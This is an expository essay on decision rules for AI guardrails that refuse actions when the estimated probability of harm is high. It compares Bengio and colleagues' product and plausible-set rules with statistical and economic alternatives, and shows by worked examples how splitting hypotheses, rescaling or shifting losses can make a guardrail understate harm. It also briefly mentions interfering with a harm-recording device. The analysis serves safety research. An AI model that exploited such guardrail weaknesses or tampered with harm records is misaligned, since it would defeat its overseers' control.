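# Choosing Cautious but Plausible Hypotheses When the True World May Lie Outside the Model Class

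## Hypotheses that fit the evidence but disagree about danger

People who must approve or refuse a risky action often have several hypotheses that fit the evidence, some of which imply that the action is far more dangerous than others do. Statisticians and decision theorists have developed many ways to act under such disagreement. One is to choose a cautious but plausible hypothesis, meaning a pessimistic one that the evidence still supports well enough, and to judge the action by the danger it would carry if that hypothesis were true. This method is easiest to justify when one of the hypotheses is in fact true. Much of the difficulty arises because in most applied work none of them is.

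The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how such disagreements arise. On the night before the launch, engineers and managers debated whether cold would cause the rubber O-rings in the booster joints to fail. The forecast was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had taken place below 53°F. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, used the data available that night to fit six statistical models of the probability that a joint's primary O-ring erodes. (An O-ring fails only when erosion coincides with a second fault, so this is not the probability of losing the shuttle.) In five of the models, the probability depends on temperature or a related variable. These five give nearly the same predictions over the range of temperatures in which shuttles had flown, but at 31°F their mean erosion probabilities range from 0.54 to 0.97. In the sixth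 model, temperature has no effect, a view favoured by some of those involved in the launch decision, and the probability is 0.05.

### The committee with one correct member

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers the same problem in the design of a guardrail, a check that rejects an AI system's proposed action when the risk of harm is too high. The paper describes a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world that fits the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Each member gives a probability that the proposed action will lead to harm.

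Averaging these probabilities gives each member equal weight, which works well enough when the majority agrees with the correct member but can understate the danger when it doesn't. Suppose that nine members of a committee of ten put the probability of harm at 0.01, and the tenth, the correct one, puts it at 0.90. The average is 0.099, so a rule that blocks actions above 0.10 would allow this one.

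The committee could instead go by its most pessimistic member. Because one member is correct, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the highest estimate. But this rule lets any single alarmist block a decision. Bengio and colleagues note that real committee members are not equally wise, so they use Bayesian probability to account for how plausible each theory is.

### Plausibility, harm and distance from the truth

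A *hypothesis*, in what follows, is a full probabilistic account of the observations that also assigns a probability of harm to each action. (Other authors write "theory", "model" or "world-model".) The *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses that the reasoner considers at all. Before seeing data, the reasoner gives each hypothesis $h$ a *prior* probability $P(h)$. The *likelihood* $P(D \mid h)$ is the probability of the data $D$ if $h$ is true; for independent observations it is the product of the probabilities of the single observations. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior weight*:

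$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

The denominator sums over the whole class so that the weights add up to one. A hypothesis outside the class gets no weight, however well it would have predicted the data.

Draper gave his six shuttle models equal priors, so any differences in their posterior weights come from the likelihood. The no-effect model received a weight of 0.005, while the three leading models, which differ only in the shape of the curve linking temperature to erosion, received 0.282, 0.286 and 0.300. By his approximation, the data were roughly fifty to sixty times more likely under any of the three leaders than under the no-effect model, but they barely distinguished the leaders from one another.

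The *harm probability* of an action $a$ under hypothesis $h$ is $P(H = 1 \mid a, h, D)$, where $H$ equals 1 if a specified bad outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. Bengio and colleagues allow any definition of harm that can be written as a yes-or-no event.

Two more terms concern the relation between the class and the world. The *true distribution* is the process that in fact generates the data. A class that contains it is *realizable*; a class that does not is *misspecified*. To measure how far a hypothesis lies from the true distribution $p^*$, statisticians use the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), also known as relative entropy:

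$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p^*}\left[\log \frac{p^*(z)}{h(z)}\right]$$

This is the average amount per observation by which the log-likelihood of $h$ falls below that of the truth, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For a fair coin and a hypothesis that gives heads probability 0.6, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.4)$, or about 0.020 nats. Over 100 tosses the expected loss is about 2 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood about 7.7 times smaller than that of the true hypothesis. A hypothesis that gives heads probability 0.9 loses about 0.51 nats per toss on average. If these two hypotheses made up the whole class, the class would be misspecified, and the one with heads at 0.6 would be the *closest hypothesis*, the member with the smallest divergence from the truth.

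The divergence also determines how fast learning happens. Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent draws from the true distribution and the class is realizable, the log ratio of the true hypothesis's weight to a rival $h$'s weight grows on average by exactly $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, h)$ per observation. False hypotheses that predict the observations badly therefore lose weight quickly.

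But the divergence covers only the observations. Two hypotheses can predict them equally well and still assign different harm probabilities to an action that nobody has tried, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* gives causal models as an example. Even unlimited passive observation can leave several causal models compatible with the data, and those models can differ about what happens when someone intervenes. The joint paper has a second example, in which one hypothesis sets $H = 1$ when harm has occurred and its rival sets $H = 1$ when a recording device has registered harm. While the device works, the ratio of their posterior weights stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Only an action that interferes with the device would reveal the difference.

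### Three simple answers

A small example with three hypotheses makes the choices concrete.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Harm probability of the action | Weight × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

Equal priors would give these weights if, for instance, the data were 45 times as likely under A as under C, and 4 times as likely under B as under C. Suppose again that the decision-maker refuses any action whose probability of harm exceeds 0.10.

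Trusting the most probable hypothesis gives a harm probability of 0.01, so the action goes ahead, even though hypotheses with a tenth of the total weight put the probability at 0.30 or more. Much of applied statistics works this way. The analyst searches the data for the best model and then treats that model as known to be correct. Draper objects that the search shows the analyst is uncertain about the model, but the answer leaves that uncertainty out. His most expensive example is a set of oil-price forecasts from 1980. A working group at Stanford ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios and focused its report on one "reference" scenario, which implied a 1986 price of between 27 and 51 dollars a barrel. The actual price was about 13 dollars. One of the other eleven scenarios had been fairly close to what happened. When Draper included all twelve with reasonable weights, 13 dollars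 was still unlikely, but no longer out of the question. Bengio makes a similar complaint about machine learning, where standard training tends to settle on one of many hypotheses that fit the data, and the system can then be confidently wrong.

Draper's own remedy is the average over hypotheses, weighted by the posterior:

$$0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.08 \times 0.30 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.051$$

The case for this number is strong. If the weights are right, harm will follow about 5.1 per cent of the time over many decisions like this one, and nobody could make a better estimate from the same information. A decision-maker who trusts the weights and wants the best result on average has no reason to consider any other measure of the risk.

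The average of 0.051 does not bound the harm probability, which is about six times as high if B is true and nearly eighteen times as high if C is true. In either case, approving the action breaks a promise to keep the risk of each approved action below 0.10. The average also depends heavily on small weights that the reasoner may know only roughly. Moving 0.08 of the weight from A to C raises it from 0.051 to 0.122, which is enough to reverse the decision.

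A single averaged probability may also be inadequate for representing this kind of ignorance. The standard thought experiment is Daniel Ellsberg's, which Formenti (2026) retells in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first requires the probability of black to be below one in three and the second requires it to be above. The orthodox view is that these people are mistaken, because they violate an axiom of Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Formenti contends that preferring known odds is defensible, at least when the stakes are high. The thought experiment doesn't settle that dispute,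 but it does show that many careful people would distinguish between a harm probability of 0.051 that everyone agrees on and one obtained by averaging A, B and C, while the average treats them the same.

The remaining option is to take the worst case over all hypotheses, which gives 0.90, so the decision-maker refuses. Decision theorists trace this rule to the statistician Abraham Wald and usually state it in terms of utility, as choosing the action whose lowest expected utility across the models is highest. The rule keeps the committee's guarantee, but it ignores the evidence unless the evidence rules a hypothesis out altogether. Even if C had a weight of one in a million, the result would still be 0.90. Adding a far-fetched hypothesis D with a harm probability of 0.99 would raise it to 0.99, though nobody would have learned anything about the action. In a rich enough class, some hypothesis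 will assign a high probability of harm to almost any action, including harmless ones, and refusing everything has its own drawbacks. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) similarly warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that allowing for too many ways a model might be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision.

### Chance, ambiguity and misspecification

The example mixes different sorts of uncertainty. Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, who apply the theory to climate policy, separate three, following a division that Formenti credits to Hansen and Marinacci:

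- *Risk* is chance within a hypothesis. Even someone who knew B to be true could not say whether this particular action would end in harm, only that the probability is 0.30.
- *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which hypothesis in the class is right. The weights 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 describe it.
- *Misspecification* is the possibility that none of them is right.

Nothing in the table represents misspecification. Bayes' rule makes the weights of A, B and C add up to one even if all three are badly wrong. Some probability could be reserved for "other", but Draper concludes that the problem of how much to reserve, and where in the space of models to put it, has no solution. A guardrail would also need a harm probability for "other", and nobody has a theory from which to compute one.

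One option is to enlarge the class until it must contain the truth, and Bengio proposes something close to this. Hypotheses would be computer programs of any length, with higher priors for shorter ones. He assumes that this class contains the correct hypothesis, or at least the best one a human could conceive, though the best conceivable hypothesis may still be false. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's plain-language summary of the joint paper, correspondingly assumes a "sufficiently broad prior". Draper's arithmetic suggests that choosing among so many hypotheses would take a great deal of data. A fully general distribution over sequences of just ten yes-or-no outcomes has 1,023 free parameters, and the number roughly doubles with each further outcome, so the space of models grows much faster than the evidence for choosing among them. Draper argues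 that in practice the analyst has to give most conceivable models a prior of zero.

Decision theorists have often followed Wald in assuming that the model class contains the truth, and they have made much progress without that assumption only recently. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) calls the assumption often questionable and compares the correct model to the phoenix in an old Italian libretto, which everyone says exists but nobody can find. The statistician George Barnard, whom Draper quotes, held that when making a decision one can only suppose that one has covered the possibilities, while staying open to later evidence that one has not. This seems right as a description of how calculations work, since every posterior is relative to some class, but it doesn't help us decide how much margin to leave for the class being wrong.

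When the model class is misspecified, no hypothesis in it is true, so a weight of 0.90 on A cannot be the probability that A is true. Ghirri and colleagues suggest interpreting a prior weight as the belief that a model is the best available approximation to the correct one. Under that interpretation, 0.051 is an average over approximations rather than the probability of harm, and the best approximation to past observations may be a poor guide to the danger of a new action. The worst-case estimate is also unreliable. If the true probability of harm is 0.95, even the highest estimate in the table is too low, because the model class doesn't include the correct hypothesis.

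For A, B and C, a sensible answer presumably lies between 0.051 and 0.90. The question is which number in that range a decision-maker should act on and why, and whether that reason still holds when the true distribution is none of the three.

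## Rules for choosing a cautious but plausible hypothesis

A decision-maker who wants a number between the average of 0.051 and the worst case of 0.90 must decide how plausible a pessimistic hypothesis has to be before it counts. Some rules weigh plausibility against harm, so an improbable hypothesis can be chosen if it implies that the action is dangerous enough. Others set a minimum plausibility and take the worst case among the hypotheses that meet it. For A, B and C, the answers range from 0.01 to 0.90 depending on the rule and its settings, and describing the same hypotheses differently changes some of these answers.

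### Multiplying plausibility by harm

The *product rule* of Bengio and colleagues selects, for a proposed action $a$, the hypothesis

$$\tilde h = \arg\max_h \; P(h \mid D)\, P(H = 1 \mid a, h, D)$$

and compares the harm probability under $\tilde h$ with the threshold for refusal. The products for A, B and C are 0.009, 0.024 and 0.018, so the rule selects B, puts the probability of harm at 0.30 and refuses the action. The number it acts on is B's own harm probability of 0.30, not the product of 0.024. B's weight helps to select it and then plays no further part.

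Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes the trade easier to see:

$$\tilde h = \arg\max_h \; \Big[ \log P(H = 1 \mid a, h, D) \;-\; \big(-\log P(h \mid D)\big) \Big]$$

The term $-\log P(h \mid D)$ penalizes implausible hypotheses, by 0.11 nats for A, 2.53 for B and 3.91 for C. C assigns three times B's harm probability, which adds 1.10 nats to its score, but it has a quarter of B's weight, which increases the penalty by 1.39 nats, so B still scores higher. In general, a hypothesis with $1/k$ of another's weight scores higher only if it assigns more than $k$ times the harm probability.

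Since no harm probability exceeds 1, a hypothesis with a weight below 0.024 cannot displace B. The far-fetched hypothesis D, which raised the worst-case answer to 0.99, has no effect here if its weight is one in a million. More data also tends to reduce the pessimism, because a hypothesis that predicts badly keeps losing weight, and a high harm probability can offset only a limited amount of that loss.

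The rule selects a cautious hypothesis separately for each action. It may select B for one action and C for the next, so a series of decisions need not fit any single hypothesis.

### The worst case among plausible hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues also give a *plausible-set rule*. Rank the hypotheses from most to least probable as $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and keep $h_n$ if

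$$P(h_n \mid D) \;\geq\; \alpha \sum_{m \leq n} P(h_m \mid D)$$

A hypothesis stays if it holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The decision-maker then acts on the highest harm probability among the hypotheses that stay. A always stays, because nothing ranks above it. B holds 0.08 out of 0.98, or 8.2 per cent, and C holds 2 per cent. With $\alpha = 0.10$, only A stays and the harm probability used is 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.05$, B also stays and it rises to 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.01$, all three stay and it rises to 0.90.

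The set is always finite, even in an infinite class, because each new member must have at least a fixed fraction of a growing total weight. The set can have at most 90 members when the leading hypothesis has a weight of 0.01 and $\alpha = 0.05$, according to the bound from Bengio and colleagues.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses total weight instead. Its rule, designed for a learning agent, adds hypotheses in descending order of weight until their total exceeds a fraction $\beta$, then takes the worst case over that group. With $\beta = 0.95$, the group is A and B, whose weights add up to 0.98, and the harm probability is 0.30. With $\beta = 0.99$, the group also includes C, and the harm probability rises to 0.90.

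The two rules agree on this example but can differ greatly when the posterior has a long tail. Suppose one hypothesis has weight 0.50 and 5,000 others have weight 0.0001 each. The rule with $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps only the first hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter's rule with $\beta = 0.95$ also keeps more than 4,500 of the others, any one of which can determine the answer.

A third rule uses the likelihood alone to decide which hypotheses are plausible. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) model a decision-maker who considers many theories of how the data arose and keeps only those under which the data were at least a chosen fraction as likely as under the best-fitting theory. In the example, the likelihoods of A, B and C are in the ratio 45 to 4 to 1, so B's is 4/45 (0.089) of A's and C's is 1/45 (0.022). A cut-off of 0.05 keeps A and B, and the worst case between them is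 0.30.

When each theory is a single value of one unknown parameter, this rule is a standard large-sample significance test. A cut-off of about 0.147 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent level, and a cut-off of 0.05 corresponds to a level of about 1.4 per cent. Epstein and Schneider repeat the test after every observation, so a theory that failed earlier can return if later data favour it.

Their theories can also include features of the world that change from one observation to the next and nobody can learn. In their example, someone draws one ball each period from a new urn of five black and white balls. A coin toss at the start sets the colour of one of the five, the "coin ball", in every urn. An administrator chooses the other four afresh for each urn, with at least one of each colour. After five draws, three of them black, a decision-maker with a cut-off of 0.1 puts the probability that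 the coin ball is black anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on which surviving theory about the administrators is right. More draws would eventually reveal the coin ball's colour, but not the colours of the other four balls in the next urn.

The usual axiomatic basis for taking a worst case over a set is *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. It values an option $f$ at

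$$\min_{p \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]$$

where $C$ is a set of probability distributions and $u$ is utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler started from axioms about preferences and showed that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if by this formula. Uncertainty aversion is one of the axioms: a person indifferent between two options never thinks a mixture of them worse. Another is certainty independence, by which two equally good options remain equally good after the person mixes each with the same sure outcome. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixtures with any option, sure or not.

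The weaker axiom allows the common choices in Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls. If $C$ contains every possible mix of black and yellow, the worst-case chance of winning is one in three for red and zero for black. It is two in three for "black or yellow" and one in three for "red or yellow".

The axioms imply that some set $C$ exists, but they don't determine which hypotheses should be in it. Each of the plausible-set rules above gives a way to choose them. *Confidence and ambiguity* develops another, in which the set depends on an "implausibility measure" over probability functions and on what is at stake. For instance, a decision-maker might use $\alpha = 0.05$ when the possible harm is reversible and $\alpha = 0.01$ when it isn't.

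### Averaging over the worst tenth

All these sets have sharp edges. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.08 to 0.09 removes B and lowers the answer from 0.30 to 0.01. A compromise is to average the harm probability over only the most pessimistic part of the posterior, a measure that risk managers call *conditional value at risk*. The worst tenth of the weight in the example consists of C's 0.02 and B's 0.08, which gives

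$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.30}{0.10} = 0.42$$

The fraction sets the degree of caution. Averaging over the whole posterior gives the ordinary average of 0.051, the worst half gives 0.092, the worst twentieth gives 0.54, and the worst fiftieth or less gives 0.90. Between these values, the result varies smoothly with the fraction.

The worst-tenth average can also be read as allowing for doubt about the weights. It is the highest average you can get by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by any factor from zero to ten, as long as the weights still add up to one. Here that means raising B to 0.80 and C to 0.20, which leaves nothing for A. The result, 0.42, is still an average, and if C is correct, the true risk is more than twice as high.

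### Weighted losses in statistics and economics

The idea of multiplying plausibility by a bad outcome is older than its use in guardrails. Cattaneo (2005), in *Likelihood-Based Statistical Decisions*, called his version the *minimax plausibility-weighted loss* criterion. It starts from a loss $L(h, d)$, the cost of decision $d$ if hypothesis $h$ is true, and chooses the decision that minimises

$$\sup_h \; \mathrm{lik}(h)\, L(h, d)$$

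Here $\mathrm{lik}(h)$ is the likelihood of $h$, which can be divided by the largest likelihood in the class so that the best-fitting hypothesis has the value 1. The supremum is the largest value, or the limit the values approach if no hypothesis attains a largest value. A prior is optional. Cattaneo treats prior knowledge as if it were the likelihood from earlier data, and represents complete ignorance by giving every hypothesis the same value.

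Cattaneo's criterion resembles the product rule but leads to different decisions. Let the loss from allowing the action be its harm probability, and let the loss from refusing be fixed. With relative likelihoods of 1, 0.089 and 0.022, the weighted losses from allowing are 0.010, 0.027 and 0.020. The criterion uses the largest, so it allows the action whenever the loss from refusing exceeds 0.027. Minimising the posterior average loss would allow it only above 0.051. The criterion is therefore more permissive than averaging in this case, even though it uses the largest weighted loss. The product rule is strict because it uses the weights only to select B, then applies B's full harm probability of 0.30.

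In *Likelihood decision functions*, Cattaneo (2013) adjusts caution by weighting each hypothesis by $\mathrm{lik}(h)^\kappa$. In the example, C has the largest weighted harm when $\kappa$ is below about 0.79, B when it is between about 0.79 and 1.41, and A when it is higher. Cattaneo compares this criterion with one that uses a likelihood cut-off, as Epstein and Schneider do. As the exponent or the cut-off falls to zero, both criteria approach the worst case over every hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out. With a very large exponent or a cut-off close to 1, both rely on the best-fitting hypothesis, except when the weighted loss is infinite for every exponent.

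The same paper shows how the losses from the two kinds of mistake can determine the cut-off. Suppose that approving a dangerous action has a loss of 20 and refusing a safe one has a loss of 1. With an exponent of 1, Cattaneo's criterion allows the action only if every hypothesis under which it is dangerous has a relative likelihood below 1/20, or 0.05. If "dangerous" means a harm probability above 0.10, the hypothesis to check is B, whose relative likelihood of 0.089 is too high for the action to be approved. If the losses were 10 and 1, the limit would be 0.10 and the criterion would allow the action.

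Cattaneo's numerical comparisons support weighting by loss when overestimates and underestimates lead to different losses. One comparison involves estimating the mean of a normal distribution when the loss from an overestimate is nine times the loss from an underestimate of the same size. The usual estimate, the sample mean, does not account for this asymmetry. The plausibility-weighted estimate is lower than the sample mean, and its expected loss is smaller by a factor of about 2.21, compared with about 2.27 for the best estimator of this type. These comparisons assume that the statistical model is correct. Cattaneo also warns that any criterion that depends on the data only through the likelihood can perform arbitrarily badly over repeated samples in particular problems.

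Economists have a counterpart in which the weight divides a gain. Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*, give every probability distribution $p$ a degree of confidence $\varphi(p)$ between 0 and 1, discard those below a threshold $\alpha_0$, and value an option at

$$\min_{p:\, \varphi(p) \geq \alpha_0} \; \frac{1}{\varphi(p)}\, \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]$$

with utility set to zero at the worst outcome. Dividing by a small number makes the option look better, so a pessimistic distribution affects the value only if the decision-maker has enough confidence in it. In logarithms, $-\log \varphi(p)$ is again a penalty for implausibility. If confidence is always either 0 or 1, the formula reduces to maxmin expected utility. In the general case the axioms are weaker than Gilboa and Schmeidler's, since two equally good options need to remain equally good only when the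 person mixes both with the worst outcome, rather than with any sure outcome.

This formula too can be much less cautious than the product rule. Suppose that harm has utility 0 and no harm has utility 1, and take the relative likelihoods as degrees of confidence. A gives the action a value of 0.99, B gives 0.70/0.089, or about 7.9, and C gives 0.10/0.022, or 4.5. The minimum is A's, and C's probability of harm would have to be above about 0.978 to change it. *On the Confidence Preferences Model* (2011), by the same two economists, helps to explain this by showing that even a person who maximises ordinary expected utility under one distribution fits the formula with some confidence in other distributions. For example, someone convinced that a coin is fair could have a confidence of 0.8 in a coin that lands tails 40 per cent of the time. A bet on tails is then worth 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, the same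 as with the fair coin, so giving some weight to a pessimistic hypothesis doesn't by itself make a decision-maker cautious.

### Copies of the same hypothesis

Hypothesis classes often contain duplicates or near-duplicates, such as computer programs that have different code but make the same predictions. Suppose B is actually ten such programs, each with a weight of 0.008, and C is another ten, each with a weight of 0.002. Each copy of B then has a product of 0.0024 and each copy of C has 0.0018, while A still has 0.009. The product rule now selects A, and its answer drops from 0.30 to 0.01, even though neither the evidence nor anyone's beliefs about the action have changed.

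| Rule | Original three | B and C split into ten each | Only B split into ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Plausible set, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Plausible set, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Total weight, $\beta = 0.95$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood cut-off of 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average over the worst tenth | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
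| Posterior average | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The plausible-set rule is just as vulnerable to splitting. Even with $\alpha = 0.01$ it excludes both B and C, because the first copy of B holds only 0.9 per cent of the combined weight of itself and A. Cohen and Hutter's rule gives the same answer when both hypotheses split. If only B splits, however, C moves up to second place and enters the group, which raises the answer to 0.90. The same change makes the product rule select C. Splitting can therefore make a rule reckless or too cautious, depending on which hypothesis it affects.

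Splitting B into copies does not change the two averages, because they depend only on the total weight at each level of harm. It does not affect the likelihood cut-off either, because every copy fits the data exactly as well as B did. Cattaneo's criterion is also unaffected, since it scores a group of hypotheses by its best member rather than by a sum. However, ignoring the prior gives a contrived hypothesis, built after the fact to match the data and predict disaster, as much influence as a simple one that fits equally well. Cattaneo's optional prior can reduce the contrived hypothesis's influence, and copies still have no effect if each keeps the original's full prior value.

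Bengio and colleagues assume for the product rule that all hypotheses are distinct as distributions over the observations, and note that this assumption fails in their own simulation, where an agent chooses among the ten arms of a slot machine. Each arm has a list of ten yes-or-no features, and each hypothesis is a list of ten zeros and ones that determines how much each feature contributes to the reward. If two features occur in exactly the same arms, a hypothesis that credits one of them predicts the same rewards as an otherwise identical hypothesis that credits the other.

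Merging exact duplicates would help where someone can recognise them, but it wouldn't deal with near-duplicates. Ten versions of B with harm probabilities between 0.295 and 0.305 are all distinct, so each would still have a weight of only about 0.008.

The plausible-set rule formally permits duplicates, but $\alpha$ must then shrink with the prior weight of a single copy. In the table's second case, dividing $\alpha$ by ten restores the original answers, 0.30 at $\alpha = 0.005$ and 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.001$. To make this correction, the decision-maker must know how finely the class divides its hypotheses.

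### Changing the scale

Continuous parameters raise the same problem in another form, because a single parameter value has a probability density rather than a weight. Suppose an action has caused no harm in twelve independent trials, and the prior on its harm probability $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The posterior density is $13(1-\theta)^{12}$. A natural extension of the product rule maximises density times harm, which is proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)^{12}$ and peaks at $\theta = 1/13$, or about 0.077. A decision-maker with a harm threshold of 0.10 would approve the action.

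Suppose a colleague with the same prior beliefs and the same data describes the same hypotheses by their log-odds, $\log(\theta/(1-\theta))$, as statisticians often do. Converting the density to the new scale multiplies it by $\theta(1-\theta)$, so the product becomes proportional to $\theta^2(1-\theta)^{13}$. This peaks at 2/15, or 0.133, so the colleague refuses.

Bengio and colleagues avoid densities by assuming a countable class, in which each hypothesis can have a weight. The difficulty can return when someone approximates a continuous parameter with a grid. An evenly spaced grid over $\theta$ gives roughly the first answer, and one over the log-odds gives roughly the second. Groups formed by adding hypotheses in order of density also depend on the scale.

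A likelihood-based product doesn't have this defect. The likelihood of no harm in twelve trials is $(1-\theta)^{12}$ on either scale, because it is calculated for a single hypothesis rather than an interval around it. Multiplying it by the harm probability gives a peak at 1/13 on both scales. Cattaneo requires every likelihood decision criterion to be invariant in this way and observes that Bayesian criteria are not when there are infinitely many hypotheses. His objection concerns the choice of prior, since no ordinary prior treats all relabellings of an infinite class alike. Once the two colleagues share a prior and convert it correctly, they get the same posterior average, 1/14 or 0.071, and the same average over the worst tenth, 0.22, but the peak of density times harm probability still depends on the scale.

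### Adding a constant to every loss

The lemma behind the product rule covers any bounded, non-negative function of the hypotheses, so one could apply the rule to graded losses such as money or injuries. Unlike harm that either happens or doesn't, these losses often have no natural zero, and the choice of zero can change which hypothesis the rule selects. For example, adding 0.02 to the harm figures of A, B and C changes the weighted values from 0.009, 0.024 and 0.018 to 0.027, 0.0256 and 0.0184, so the rule selects A instead of B.

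Cattaneo's criterion has the same sensitivity. If refusing carries a loss of 0.02, refusing is better under the criterion, because allowing scores 0.027. Suppose an inspector then charges a fee of 0.02 whatever the decision. Allowing now scores 0.030 and refusing 0.040, so allowing is better, although the fee leaves the difference between their losses unchanged under every hypothesis. In his 2005 paper, Cattaneo defends this by saying that statisticians usually compare losses by their ratio, which a common fee does change. That seems a weak defence when the losses are units of harm and the fee is unavoidable.

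He also offers two remedies. One is to replace each loss by *regret*, the difference between the loss of a decision and the loss of the best decision under the same hypothesis. Any common fee then cancels. With refusal at 0.02, the largest weighted regret is 0.025 for allowing and 0.010 for refusing, so the decision-maker refuses with or without the fee. The other remedy replaces the largest weighted loss by a Choquet integral, which adds up, over all levels of loss, the plausibility that the loss exceeds that level. For allowing the action this gives

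$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.29 \times 0.089 + 0.60 \times 0.022 \approx 0.049$$

against 0.02 for refusing. The fee raises both totals by 0.02, and the decision remains to refuse. Cattaneo nevertheless keeps the original criterion for most purposes, because the Choquet version loses its extreme simplicity.

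## What the rules guarantee when the truth is in the class

For A, B and C, the rules give estimates of the probability of harm between 0.01 and 0.90, so a decision-maker needs some reason to believe that the chosen estimate is not below the true probability. Bengio and colleagues prove several results that provide such a reason, all of which assume that the hypothesis class contains the true distribution as a hypothesis $h^*$ with a prior above zero. If the observations are independent, the product rule stops understating the probability of harm after some finite time. If they aren't, other bounds hold from the start, but only with a probability that the decision-maker sets in advance.

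Below, $q_h(a)$ is short for the harm probability $P(H = 1 \mid a, h, D)$.

### Independent observations

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the class is countable, and no two hypotheses are the same distribution over observations. Then a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob implies that the posterior weight of $h^*$ tends to 1 with probability one.

The proof treats the true hypothesis as a random draw from the prior, and the data as draws from that hypothesis. The posterior weight of $h$ is then the probability, given the data so far, that $h$ was the hypothesis drawn. As the number of independent observations grows without limit, the frequency of each kind of observation converges to its true probability, so the full sequence determines the distribution that produced it. The weight therefore tends to 1 for the hypothesis that was drawn and to 0 for every other,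 except in cases with a total probability of zero.

Doob's theorem assumes that the truth is drawn from the prior. This isn't so in the real problem, but the guarantee carries over to each $h^*$ in a countable class because every hypothesis can be given positive prior probability. If the posterior failed to converge with positive probability when $h^*$ was true, then under the theorem's assumption there would be a positive probability that $h^*$ was drawn and the posterior failed to converge, which the theorem rules out.

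Once the weight of $h^*$ stays above one half, every rival has less than one half. So there is a time $N$ after which $h^*$ is always the most probable hypothesis. The guarantee for the product rule then takes two inequalities. If $\tilde h$ is the hypothesis that the rule selects for action $a$,

$$P(h^* \mid D)\, q_{\tilde h}(a) \;\geq\; P(\tilde h \mid D)\, q_{\tilde h}(a) \;\geq\; P(h^* \mid D)\, q_{h^*}(a)$$

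The left inequality holds because $h^*$ has the largest weight, and the right one because $\tilde h$ has the largest product. Dividing by the weight of $h^*$ gives $q_{\tilde h}(a) \geq q_{h^*}(a)$, so the rule's estimate is at least the true harm probability.

The time $N$ depends only on the posterior weights, so the same $N$ applies to every action, including actions nobody had thought of while collecting the data. But the decision-maker doesn't know $N$, because it depends on which hypothesis is true and on the particular data sequence. Suppose a coin is fair, and a rival hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.6 has a thousand times the prior of the truth. The truth's log-weight starts 6.9 nats below the rival's and gains about 0.020 nats on it per toss on average, so the two are equal in expectation only after about 340 tosses. The truth would take longer to outweigh a rival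 closer to it, and a rich class may contain very close ones.

Before $N$, the product rule's answer can be too low. With the posterior for A, B and C, the answer is 0.30, which is a third of the real probability if C is true. It stays too low until C has gained enough weight.

After $N$, the simplest rule, trusting the most probable hypothesis, would also be safe, because that hypothesis is then the true one and its harm probability is exactly right. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the product rule. Its advantage comes before $N$. A less probable hypothesis can have the largest product only if it assigns a higher harm probability, so the product rule never gives a lower harm probability than the most probable hypothesis does. The product rule is safe whenever trusting the most probable hypothesis is safe, and sometimes when that isn't, for example if B is true.

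The guarantee is also one-sided, because it does not prevent the rule from refusing harmless actions. If an action is harmless, so that $q_{h^*}(a) = 0$, the product of the true hypothesis's weight and harm probability is zero, however large the weight. Any rival with positive weight and a positive harm probability has a larger product, and if the selected rival gives a harm probability of 0.50, the rule refuses the action. More data will reduce the rival's weight but may never change the decision.

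Two of the assumptions, that the class is countable and that the data are independent, are restrictive. In an uncountable class, such as one with a continuous parameter, it is hard to say for which truths the posterior converges, although standard results cover smooth models with finitely many parameters. Independence is harder to arrange for an agent that learns while it acts, because what it has seen affects what it does and therefore what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues suggest getting independent data by running a fixed policy many times and sampling observations at random from the runs, but they call the independence assumption unrealistic.

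### The true hypothesis seldom loses most of its weight

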